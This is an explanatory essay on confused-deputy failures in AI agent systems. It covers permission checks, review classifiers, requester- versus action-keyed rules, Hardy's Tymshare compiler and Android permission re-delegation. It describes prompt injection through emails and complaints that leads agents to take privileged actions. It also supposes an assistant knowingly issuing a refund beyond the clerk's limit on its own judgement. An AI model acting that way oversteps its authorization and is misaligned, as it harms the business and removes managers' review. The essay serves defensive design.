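# Privileged Actions That Escape Review by an Indirect Route: Confused Deputies in AI Agent Systems

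## How AI agents get permissions and how their actions are reviewed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents edit code, send email, query databases and pay bills, and the organisations that run them usually want some of those actions to be reviewed first. A payment, a deletion or a change of access rights is a privileged action, meaning one that only some people or programs may cause. Whether an action is reviewed often depends on who or what submits the request, so the same action can escape review when a different person or program submits it.

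Suppose a shop lets its clerks refund up to $100 without approval. If a clerk submits a $900 refund from their own account, the payment system holds it until a manager approves. The shop's AI assistant also has an account on the payment system, with no refund limit because managers use the assistant too. When a clerk asks the assistant for the $900 refund, the assistant submits it from its own account and the customer gets the money without a manager's approval. This can happen without a stolen password or a software malfunction, and the clerk may well have acted in good faith. The shop can close the gap by holding every large refund, whichever account submits it, or by having the assistant pass on the clerk's name so that the clerk's limit applies. But someone first has to notice that clerks can get the same refund through the assistant.

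The assistant is a side channel, which here means another permitted route to the same effect that bypasses review. (Cryptographers use the term differently, for secrets that leak through a device's timing or power use.) A trusted tool, a second agent or a changed setting can provide such a route. The assistant is also what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that ends up using its own rights for someone who lacks them.

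### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything else, including the loop that repeatedly calls the model, the tools, the memory and the permission checks. The running software around the model is also called the runtime. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in the versions current in July 2026.

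An agent framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library that developers import to build agents. None of the eleven runtimes imports a general-purpose framework; their makers wrote the equivalent code themselves. Barbaste and colleagues also report that the distinction between framework and harness is fading, and many people use the words loosely. For permissions, the decisions made in this layer matter more than its name. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists them: how to register and mediate tools, isolate execution, retain state, organise delegation and enforce safety checks. These are ordinary software decisions, so an engineer can inspect and change them without retraining the model.

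A tool is a function that the runtime offers to the model, with a description and a list of arguments. It might read a file, run a command or issue a refund. Many agents find outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

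Nine of the eleven coding agents can also divide work among several agents. An agent called an orchestrator splits the task and hands parts of it to subagents, which may have their own instructions, memory and credentials. In the shop, the assistant that talks to the clerk might pass the refund to a billing agent, which would add a step between the clerk and the payment system.

### One tool call from request to effect

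The clerk writes the request in plain language. The runtime sends it to the model along with a list of available tools, and the model returns a structured call containing the refund tool's name, the order number and the amount. At this point the call is only text, and no money has moved. The runtime then executes the call by sending the payment service a request and a credential, which is data that shows who is calling or what the caller may do. The payment service checks the credential, looks up the account's rights and pays. The runtime returns the result to the model, which writes a reply or proposes another call.

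Review can sit at four points on this path.

| Point | Information available there | What the shop could do about the $900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | The user's identity and the list of tools on offer | Leave the refund tool out of a clerk's session |
| Between the proposed call and its execution | The exact call and its arguments, the conversation, usually the user's identity | Stop a refund above the clerk's own limit |
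| At the service | The exact request and the credential; the user's name only if the runtime passes it on | Hold large refunds from every account |
| After the effect | The logs of the runtime and the service | Find the refund the next morning and try to recover the money |

The user's identity is easily lost when a request passes through several agents. Surapani and colleagues describe how the orchestrator summarises the task, the subagent receives only a partial description, and the final call carries a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. They call the resulting action "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization". They therefore argue that the system should decide whether to allow each call at the moment of execution, when it can still consider the user, the task, the arguments and the policy together. The shop's only check is at the payment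 service, which doesn't receive the clerk's name.

Much also depends on which credential the runtime attaches. An API key is a secret string that anyone who has it can use. A token issued under OAuth, the standard that lets a person authorize one application to act on their account at another, is narrower because its scopes limit what the application can do. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email doesn't specify which recipient or task the user had in mind. A workload identity proves which running program is making a call, but not on whose behalf.

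In practice, people often skip these distinctions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes users who share their credentials with agents, and developers who run agents on their own machines under their own accounts. A clerk's assistant set up that way would at least have the clerk's refund limit, but it would also have every other right the clerk has, and the logs would attribute its actions to the clerk. NIST advises giving each agent its own identity and binding that identity to the user or system operating it. The shop's assistant had its own account, but nothing tied a given request to the clerk behind it.

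When an agent reads web pages, emails or documents, the model receives their contents as text, just as it receives the user's instructions. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent treats as an instruction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace it to a failure to separate instructions from data. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read and where strangers can leave text for it. If the shop's assistant summarised complaints and acted on a demand for a refund inside one of them, the payment records would name the assistant, even though the refund came from the demand of a customer with no account on the payment system.

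### Who is calling, and what they may do

Access control starts from the principal, which is a person, organisation, program or agent whose rights a system can represent and check. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) also treats the principal as the entity held accountable for actions. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of principals in an agent system: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the subagents and the services behind the tools. Their rights can differ. A user can request something that the operator forbids, and an operator can expose a tool that a user has no right to use, as in the refund example.

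Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether the request is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who needs a reliable way to identify each visitor and must know which visitors may enter. An agent can pass the identity check and still lack the right to act for the person using it.

Authentication worked in the shop, since the request did come from the assistant. Authorization also worked in a narrow sense, because the assistant's account had the right to issue refunds of any size. But the system didn't check whether this clerk was allowed to trigger this refund.

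The model's decision to call a tool cannot fill that gap. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", and leave the rest of the system to authenticate the principals, decide and enforce. They assume that models are unreliable judges of authority, though not necessarily malicious. On this view, instructing the assistant to respect clerks' limits may well reduce the number of bad refunds, but the model can still ignore the instruction. A limit in the runtime or the payment service applies whatever the model proposes.

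### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial apply directly to agents. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

Their 1975 airline example, which they introduce earlier in the paper to show why users need different authority, fits this principle. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that right from reservation agents to force them to refer police requests for a list to the correct level of management. If the reservation agents had an assistant that could print the lists, they could fulfil a police request without a manager reviewing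 it, which is the same gap as in the shop example.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a booking clerk. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish it when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. The question is still open, and the centre was still collecting comments in November 2026. In the shop, for example, an assistant that serves both clerks and managers through a single account needs the managers' rights, so it has too many rights whenever a clerk uses it. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing a narrow, short-lived credential only when a specific call requires one, after the system has evaluated the user, the policy and the call. That would help in the shop, provided the user's identity is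 still available at that point.

Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

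The coding agent Mistral Vibe now keeps a user's "always allow" answers from one session to the next. A user who gives that answer on Monday may not be asked again on Friday, even if by then the project contains different data or the user has moved to another team. Remembering the answer is convenient, but it is compatible with complete mediation only if the stored permission is updated when the user's authority changes.

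The payment system checked every refund and correctly identified the assistant as the source of each request, so a lack of complete mediation doesn't quite explain how the refund got through. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrate on direct access to information, and they concede that there seems to be no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently, even though the mechanics usually differ. They call this perhaps the chief defect of their approach. The defect is serious for agents because nearly everything a user does through an agent is indirect. Checking every access catches the refund only if "source" includes the person for whom the program is acting.

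### Rules, people and classifier models

The reviewer of an action can be a fixed rule, a person or a classifier model, a second model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Current coding agents often use several of these in sequence. In Codex, according to Barbaste and colleagues, written rules sort commands into those Codex may run, those that need approval and those it must never run. When a command needs approval, a separate model session called Guardian assesses the exact planned action against a policy, and a timeout or malformed answer counts as a refusal. Beneath these checks, a sandbox uses operating-system restrictions to limit what a running command can reach, but it does not check whether the command should have been run.

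Barbaste and colleagues find much the same sequence in Claude Code, and Anthropic also documents that the program applies its "deny" and explicit "ask" rules before the classifier. A person approves most file edits, shell commands and network access in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, while the classifier handles the routine approvals in auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic later extended it to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. As a result, a model now reviews routine actions for many users. Anthropic states that auto mode does not guarantee safety and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

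Other products check far less. By default, OpenCode allows most actions inside the project folder. Pi runs its built-in tools unconditionally, with all the permissions of the person who started it. Its developers defend this by arguing that users could easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

Each kind of reviewer has a weakness. A fixed rule is easy to apply and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only what its author thought of. A person can use knowledge that no rule mentions, such as a customer's history of false claims, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. A classifier can weigh context quickly, but it makes mistakes. A rule with a dollar limit, a manager, or a classifier given the shop's refund policy could each have stopped the $900 refund. The shop had a rule and a manager in place, but the rule applied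 only to clerks' accounts, so the refund never reached the manager.

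## Checking who asks and checking what is done

The shop's refund rule depends on the amount of the refund and the account that submits it. Review is requester-keyed if its outcome depends on who or what submits the request, and action-keyed if the outcome depends on the operation, its target, its arguments and its likely effect.

A rule is requester-keyed if its decision can change when a different requester submits the same action, and action-keyed if its decision can change when the same requester submits a different action. A rule that opens a door for any staff badge is only requester-keyed, and a rule that holds every refund over $100 is only action-keyed. The shop's rule is both, because it treats a clerk's $900 refund differently from the assistant's $900 refund and from a clerk's $50 refund.

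### Requests that look the same to a check

A check can use only the facts it receives. Let r be a request, including everything true about it, such as who wants it, why, and what it will do. Let k(r), the key, be the facts about r that the check receives, and let P(r) be the correct decision. Any fixed rule is a function f that turns a key into a decision, f(k(r)). Such a rule can be correct on every request only if all requests with the same key have the same correct decision.

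If k(r) = k(s), then f(k(r)) = f(k(s)), so the rule gives requests r and s the same decision. If P(r) and P(s) differ, that decision is wrong for at least one of the two requests. Conversely, if P is the same for all requests with the same key, a rule that assigns each key that value of P decides every request correctly.

In the shop, r might be a $900 refund that a clerk requests through the assistant, and s a $900 refund that a manager requests the same way. The payment service receives the same account, operation and amount for both, so no rule in that service can hold one and pay the other. Stronger authentication wouldn't change this, because the service already identifies the assistant correctly.

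The decision can have more than two possible results. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines an authorization function with three results (allow, deny and escalate) and requires the same inputs to always give the same result. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also has a "hold" result, for requests that must wait until some condition is met. The proof works for any number of results. Escalation can pass the request to someone who has more facts, such as a manager who can phone the customer. It adds much less if the manager sees only the assistant's name and an amount.

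### A hundred requests from one account

Suppose a service account, which is an account used by a program, sends 100 requests, of which 90 should be allowed and 10 should be blocked. A fixed rule whose only input is the account must treat every request the same way, so it makes 10 errors if it allows them all and 90 if it blocks them all. Deciding at random is no better, because a rule that allows each request with probability p makes 10p + 90(1 − p) errors on average, which reaches its minimum of 10 when p = 1.

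Sixty of the requests are reads, all of them sound, and 40 are payments, 10 of them bad. If the rule also receives the type of operation, it can safely allow the reads, but it still has to treat the 40 payments alike. Allowing them all makes 10 errors and stopping them all makes 30, so the minimum is still 10.

Finally, the rule could also check whether the shop has verified the destination account. If the 10 bad payments are the only ones that go to unverified accounts, the rule can stop all 10 without stopping any others.

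| Facts the rule receives | Groups the rule can tell apart | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 90 sound and 10 bad requests | 10 |
| Account and operation | 60 sound reads; 30 sound and 10 bad payments | 10 |
| Account, operation and whether the destination is verified | 60 sound reads; 30 sound payments to verified accounts; 10 bad payments to unverified accounts | 0 |

The fewest possible errors is the sum of the smaller of the two counts in each group. The zero in the last row therefore depends on no sound payment going to an unverified account. If one did, that group would contain 10 bad payments and one sound one, and the best rule would make one error.

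The type of operation looks useless in this table only because the table counts all errors equally. Suppose instead that letting a bad request through counts five times as much as stopping a sound one. If the shop knows only the account, its best rule is to allow everything, which gives a weighted error total of 50. If it knows the type of operation, it can stop all the payments and reduce the total to 30. It could also send the payments to a person, who would then read 40 requests instead of 100.

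### The same record, opened by a doctor and a visitor

The same reasoning applies to checking only the action. Suppose a doctor and a visitor each try to open the same patient's record on a ward computer. The operation, target and arguments are identical, but only the doctor should succeed. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) includes a similar hospital rule. Under ABAC, or attribute-based access control, a decision can combine facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances.

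The two actions do have different effects, since in one case a stranger learns the diagnosis. But predicting that effect requires identifying who will read the record, so the check still needs the requester's identity.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as secure only relative to a context, which includes the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated sources and their permissions. Deleting the same file can be routine cleanup in one context and destruction of data in another. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, where appropriateness depends on the content, the goal and whether the address is for work or personal use.

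*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes an authorization system for agents and compares three designs on nine case studies of attacks. A policy that checked only the arguments of tool calls blocked four. In the five it missed, as in the example of the doctor and the visitor, an impostor used a tool that the policy generally permitted, and "an action-only policy cannot distinguish a non-owner from the owner." Delegation tokens without rules about arguments blocked none, although their designers intend such tokens to work alongside a policy engine. The full design, which checks both the user and the arguments, blocked all nine. Nine cases chosen to test the author's own system can't show how common each failure is.

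### Why Clark and Wilson tied user, procedure and data together

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a combined check of who asks and what is done. Their paper compared military security policy, which was mostly about keeping secrets, with the needs of businesses, which were more concerned with fraud and error in their records. Four computing and standards bodies sponsored a workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

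In their model, a permission is a triple of a user, a procedure and a set of data. *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a set of lecture slides, lists the related rules. Only certified procedures may change protected data, and users may reach the data only through procedures they are authorized to run. The system must authenticate each user who tries to run a procedure, and must log the procedure's operation.

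Suppose a bookkeeper may use the invoice procedure to post entries to the supplier ledger. Each part of the triple rules something out:

- Without the procedure, the bookkeeper could change the ledger in any way, including by typing in a new balance.
- Without the data, the bookkeeper could run the same procedure on the payroll accounts.
- Without the user, anyone able to start the procedure could post an invoice.

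In the terms used above, removing any part gives the same key to requests that the business wants to decide differently.

The model also requires separation of duty: different people must carry out different steps of a transaction. If the bookkeeper could both record a delivery and approve payment for it, they could invent a delivery, and every step would still match a valid triple. Payments for real and invented deliveries have the same key, and the computer cannot check whether the goods arrived. A second person who has been to the loading dock can confirm whether they did.

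The shop's assistant makes this hard to enforce. Its account is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "protection group", a principal that several individuals may use. If a clerk asks the assistant to record a return and then refund it, the log shows two actions by the assistant. The log would be the same if a second clerk had independently checked the return.

### What checking the requester is good for

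The requester's identity still matters because accountability depends on it. NIST's guide warns that an organisation can lose accountability if it decides access by attributes without tracking which user made each request.

A hospital trial suggests how much it can matter to know who is behind each access. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees who had opened records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to tell them it had identified the access. Only 4 of those (2%) did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email (40%). The trial covered a single medical centre, and the emails came only after the records had been opened. The hospital could send them because its system connected each access to a person,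 which would have been impossible if the staff had all used one assistant's account.

Checking identity can also be an indirect way to check competence. A manager knows the refund policy and perhaps the customer, so a manager's request is some evidence that a competent person has considered the case. NIST's guide similarly mentions recent privacy training as a possible condition for opening medical records.

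Identity-based control also takes less effort, because someone decides once to put a person on a list and that decision covers all the person's later requests. But people accumulate rights if nobody removes them from old lists, as the same guide notes. Roles save work at first, but an organisation whose decisions depend on several conditions may need a separate role for each combination, a problem known as "role explosion". Writing good rules and keeping the facts behind them up to date takes far more effort than running the checks. *aiAuthZ* reports that its local check takes at most 0.026 milliseconds.

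Checking only the requester can give the right decision every time if each account's permissions are narrow enough. The shop could replace its one service account with two, one that can only read and one that can only pay verified destinations. It could then allow a request based only on which account sent it. But something still has to enforce each account's limits, which means checking the action somewhere else.

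### Whether anyone knows the correct decision

A request may have no single correct decision, though the argument so far has assumed that every request has one. For example, two sensible managers may disagree about a loyal customer with a weak claim, and then the shop has no single P until it decides whose judgement counts. Other requests have a correct decision that nobody can know in time, because it depends on whether the goods were broken when they arrived.

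Hospitals have run into this problem for decades. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians need a way to bypass them in an emergency. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital with such a mechanism and found that staff used it too often for the uses to count as exceptions. Many of the recorded reasons were uninformative, and the log was too large to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. These hospitals had a written P, but it was evidently wrong for much of their ordinary work.

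A written limit on refunds can be incomplete in the same way. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with valid permission to issue refunds up to some amount. A refund within that amount may still need consent from a manager or the customer, or may fall in a period when the business allows no refunds. The paper argues that standard authorization engines cannot determine whether these conditions apply. That seems too strong, because attribute-based control accepts the time as an input. An ordinary engine can therefore enforce a no-refund period, although someone must first write the rule, as with any other condition.

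Tsai and Bagdasarian propose having a language model write the missing rules by generating a policy for each task as it comes up, in a form that a person can verify. But *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) reports that when models generated policies several times for the same function, the policies' similarity was only about 0.76, where 1 means identical, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. If two of those policies disagree about a request, at least one is wrong.

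Siu and colleagues define the correct decision through ideal functions that identify which inputs caused an action, where those inputs came from and whether the action serves the user's objective. They acknowledge that real systems can only approximate these functions, and that doing so sometimes makes an agent much less useful. In one benchmark they cite, a prompt injection detector cut the attack success rate by 86%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

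These difficulties make it much harder to show that a check has no gap than to show that it has one. Two requests are enough to show that a key leaves out too much, if they share the key and clearly deserve different decisions, as the doctor's and the visitor's do. Showing that a key contains enough requires knowing P for every request, including those whose correct answer depends on earlier ones, such as small refunds that add up to a large sum.

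### Three rules that are hard to classify

The rule "managers may issue refunds between nine and five" depends on the requester, the action and the time. A clerk would be refused, and so would a manager who submitted the same refund at eight in the evening. Time belongs to neither the requester nor the action, and NIST's guide classes it as an "environment condition". A single rule can therefore involve both kinds of review and still depend on a fact that neither covers. The time can also change between approval and action, as when an agent gets approval at 4:59 and pays the refund at 5:01. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that the system check again when the action takes effect and reject the authorization if its required basis has changed.

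The rule "Hold every call to the refund tool" is action-keyed, but its key contains only the tool's name. That is enough if the tool only issues refunds and no other tool can issue them. If another tool can credit a customer's balance, the shop has a side channel again. If a tool can run any command, its name gives almost no information about what a particular call does, which matters for the agent frameworks examined later.

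The rule "the deployment bot may release software" grants permission based on who asks. It may work well for years if the bot runs a fixed script that releases only builds that have passed their tests, because the account then also determines the action. Surapani and colleagues note that a conventional service account runs a stable program on predefined resources, while an agent chooses its tools as it goes. If a team replaces the script with an agent but keeps the account and the rule, the agent may release an untested build because a developer asked for it. The script had checked that builds passed their tests, but the rule never required this. A fixed program isn't always safe either, as the compiler in Norm Hardy's account of the confused deputy shows.

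## The confused deputy

Around 1977, the computing company Tymshare lost billing records when a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run, overwrote them with a user's debugging output. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the problem its name. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff then had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. The billing file was also in SYSX. One user learned its name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because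 the compiler had the license, the operating system opened the file, and the output replaced the billing data.

Hardy argues that the debugging code was correct when its authors wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the license, although nobody had edited it. To notice the danger, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. Even then, he adds, it isn't clear what they should have done.

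### The fixes Hardy considered

One possible fix is for the compiler to check the file name it receives. It could refuse files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the directory didn't yet have that name when the compiler was written. Some users also had legitimate access to SYSX and might want their output there, so the right decision could depend on the user. The compiler could refuse only the billing file, but that would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone might have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

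The operating system's rules for opening files were no easier to fix. According to Hardy, every clause that allowed a new kind of access introduced security problems in previously secure programs, and every added restriction broke legitimate ones. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen logical operators ("and"s and "or"s).

Tymshare eventually added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let the compiler choose which rights to use for each file. The compiler would use its own license to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, so a user's attempt to send that output to the billing file would fail.

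This fixes the original case, but Hardy objects that it didn't extend well to others. Some applications needed more than two sets of rights, other mechanisms controlled access to things besides files, and the changes affected many parts of the system. The call also helps only if programmers remember to use it wherever it is needed.

### Serving two masters

Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" because it had both the rights of the user who ran it and its own license. It was supposed to write debugging output with the user's rights and statistics with the license, but it had no way to tell the operating system which it meant to use. Security researchers call this kind of access ambient authority: rights that apply automatically because of which user or program is running, without the request specifying which right it uses.

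Hardy also notes that the statistics file needs protection. If a user names that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler writes to it twice in a single run. One write records statistics, which is the compiler's job, and the other stores the user's output, which the user has no right to put there. The program, user, file and operation are the same both times, so a rule based only on those four facts must allow both writes or refuse both.

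Checking the requester's name would stop the $900 refund in the shop, but it would not protect the statistics file, because the compiler is supposed to do something for users that they may not do themselves. The compiler must also indicate to the operating system whose rights it is using for each write. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and gives the right to use it. Using a capability for each write provides this information.

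### A formal condition

Siu and colleagues state a condition for confused deputies in AI agent systems. Their permission graph R contains the pair (a, b) if a may access or influence b. When an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user, it is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user lacks access to the target, the agent has it, and the agent acts for the user. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee isn't allowed to access the human resources database, but the agent is, because it performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy. It should have used the employee's permissions, under which the query would have failed. If the head of human resources had asked, (user, target) would presumably be in R and the same query would be fine.

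The result depends on how narrowly the system defines a target. Suppose the employee asks only for their own salary. If the target is the whole database, the condition still classifies the agent as a confused deputy, although most employers would want it to answer. In the shop example, a broad target causes the opposite error. The clerk is allowed to use the payment system for small refunds, so if the target is the whole payment system, the condition does not flag the $900 refund. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a privilege as an operation together with a resource, which allows large refunds to be listed separately.

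Gallo's definition has four parts: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request. The last part excludes coincidences. If an agent reads every salary for the monthly payroll just after an employee asks it about parking, it isn't a confused deputy, because the question didn't cause the payroll run.

Taken literally, though, these four conditions also describe the compiler's normal operation. A user who has no right to write to the statistics file makes a request that causes the compiler, which does have that right, to write there. Gallo's definition can exclude this case because the list of privileges may include operations that a principal is entitled to cause as well as those it performs directly. Users would then be entitled to cause a new entry in the statistics, but not to overwrite the file.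 The definition still depends on someone deciding correctly which privileges to list.

Checking that an instruction came from a logged-in user doesn't prevent this failure. Siu and colleagues call it a violation of source authorization, but their formal test for that property checks only whether the source of an instruction is authenticated, and the employee is authenticated. A different test in their framework checks whether the source of the information in a tool call is allowed to send it to the call's destination. That test catches the salary query if the system treats the employee as the source. If the system treats the agent as the source because the agent composed the query, the query passes.

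An earlier definition considers what an attacker can change. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from such attacks. For every protected item that the attacker wants to alter, at least one of two things must be true:

- Nothing the attacker does affects the item's final value.
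- The attacker could have written that final value directly.

If the protected item is the record of refunds paid, a $50 refund through the assistant passes, because the clerk could have issued it directly. A $900 refund fails on both counts. The 2016 definition also covers a deputy that always writes to the same protected record but lets an attacker influence what it writes. In *Confused deputy*, a discussion among security researchers, Karp (2026) gives a narrower definition that depends on who chose the target, in which the deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else".

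### Similar failures with different fixes

A bad refund can come about in several ways, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | What happens in the shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The assistant uses its own account to issue a $900 refund for a clerk | Apply the clerk's limit to the request |
| Stolen credential | A thief uses a copied key to issue refunds from the assistant's account | Replace the key and protect the new one |
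| Impersonation | A clerk tells the assistant that they are a manager, and it believes them | Take the user's identity from the login |
| Bribed insider | A manager takes money to approve a false claim | Require a second approver and audit refunds |
| Excess privilege | The assistant can delete customer accounts, which its job never requires | Remove that right |
| Prompt injection | Text in a customer's complaint leads the assistant to issue a refund | Withhold the refund tool while the assistant reads complaints |

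Protecting tokens against theft does little to prevent confused deputies. Some systems bind a token to a particular key or connection, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it. The shop's assistant would pass this check because, as Gallo points out, the check proves who may use the token, but not that the use has anything to do with the request that caused it.

Impersonation and the confused deputy problem can occur together, as when a clerk pretends to be a manager and the assistant then pays a refund from its own account. A reliable login would show that the user is a clerk, but the refund would still go through unless the system applied the clerk's limit.

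A program can have excess privilege for years without causing harm, but excess privilege makes a confused deputy more dangerous. Tymshare's compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX but had the right to write all of them. Limiting its license to the statistics file, as least privilege requires, would have protected the billing data. The flaw would have remained, because a user could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics.

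An agent can also misuse a permission that its user shares. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipes, looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. They distinguish this from a confused deputy, which exercises permissions the user lacks. Limiting the assistant to the user's own permissions wouldn't prevent the lookup if users may read their own records. The lookup is a misuse because the request for recipes didn't call for medical records.

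Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, recommends treating it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, text entered as data runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C concludes that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection.

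A deputy can be confused without prompt injection, as the shop's assistant and Tymshare's compiler both were. Some injections don't misuse anyone's access rights, such as text on a web page that only makes an agent write a worse summary of that page.

Siu and colleagues distinguish more sharply between indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy. In their definition of indirect prompt injection, the text comes from an unauthenticated outside source, such as an email, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Their confused deputy acts for an authenticated user. An injection can be a confused deputy under Gallo's definition, if the email's author counts as the person making the request. Gallo's definition seems more useful here because the harm comes from the agent using its rights for someone who lacks them, whether or not that person has an account.

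### A deputy that agrees

In the July 2026 discussion, Mark Miller said that the attack, despite its name, "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". Earlier, the programmer Douglas Crockford had offered the example of a deputy that hands over its private key when asked. Karp replied that this isn't a confused deputy. Once the requester has the key, they no longer need the deputy, so the case is closer to giving away a credential.

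A bribed manager is clearly not a confused deputy, because the manager knowingly misuses their own right to approve refunds. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* similarly distinguishes confused deputies from collusion, in which apps cooperate to gain access they shouldn't have, and evaluates its defence against both.

The harder case is an assistant that knows the user is a clerk with a $100 limit but issues the $900 refund anyway because the customer has been waiting for a month. Nobody has deceived the assistant, but the formal conditions still hold because the clerk lacks the right to issue the refund, the assistant has that right, and the request caused the refund. Neither Siu and colleagues nor Gallo includes the deputy's knowledge in those conditions, although Siu and colleagues do describe the agent as failing to recognise whose permissions it should use.

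Now suppose the shop's owner has decided that clerks may obtain refunds of up to $1,000 through the assistant, which first checks each customer's history. If the assistant then issues the same $900 refund, nothing is wrong, because someone with the power to extend the clerks' rights has done so. The assistant can't extend those rights just by granting a clerk's request, since it has no right to change the limit.

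Rajani and colleagues make an exception for "endorsed" sections of a program, in which a deputy deliberately acts on someone else's behalf. Their example is a compiler that charges for its use. Customers can't write to the billing file directly, but they affect the bill because a longer program costs more to compile. Without the exception, every correct bill would count as an attack under their definition.

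With this exception, the definition no longer covers endorsed code. If the section that calculates bills had an error that let customers choose their own price, the program could still count as free from confused-deputy attacks. Someone must therefore check each endorsed section separately, just as the shop's owner would have to check that the assistant really looks at the customer's history.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

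On Android 2.2, each app had its own permissions, such as access to the camera, which the user approved when installing it. Apps could also send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it, and found confused deputies in the software that came with every Android 2.2 phone.

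The study covered 872 apps: the 16 core system apps, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. An app counted as at risk if it had permissions for sensitive resources and a public component that could run in the background and that other apps could call without a permission. Of the 872 apps, 320 (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 system apps.

An app at risk isn't necessarily vulnerable, because its public components might never use its permissions, or might check who is calling. Such checks seem to have been rare. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, Felt and colleagues found only one that protected them this way.

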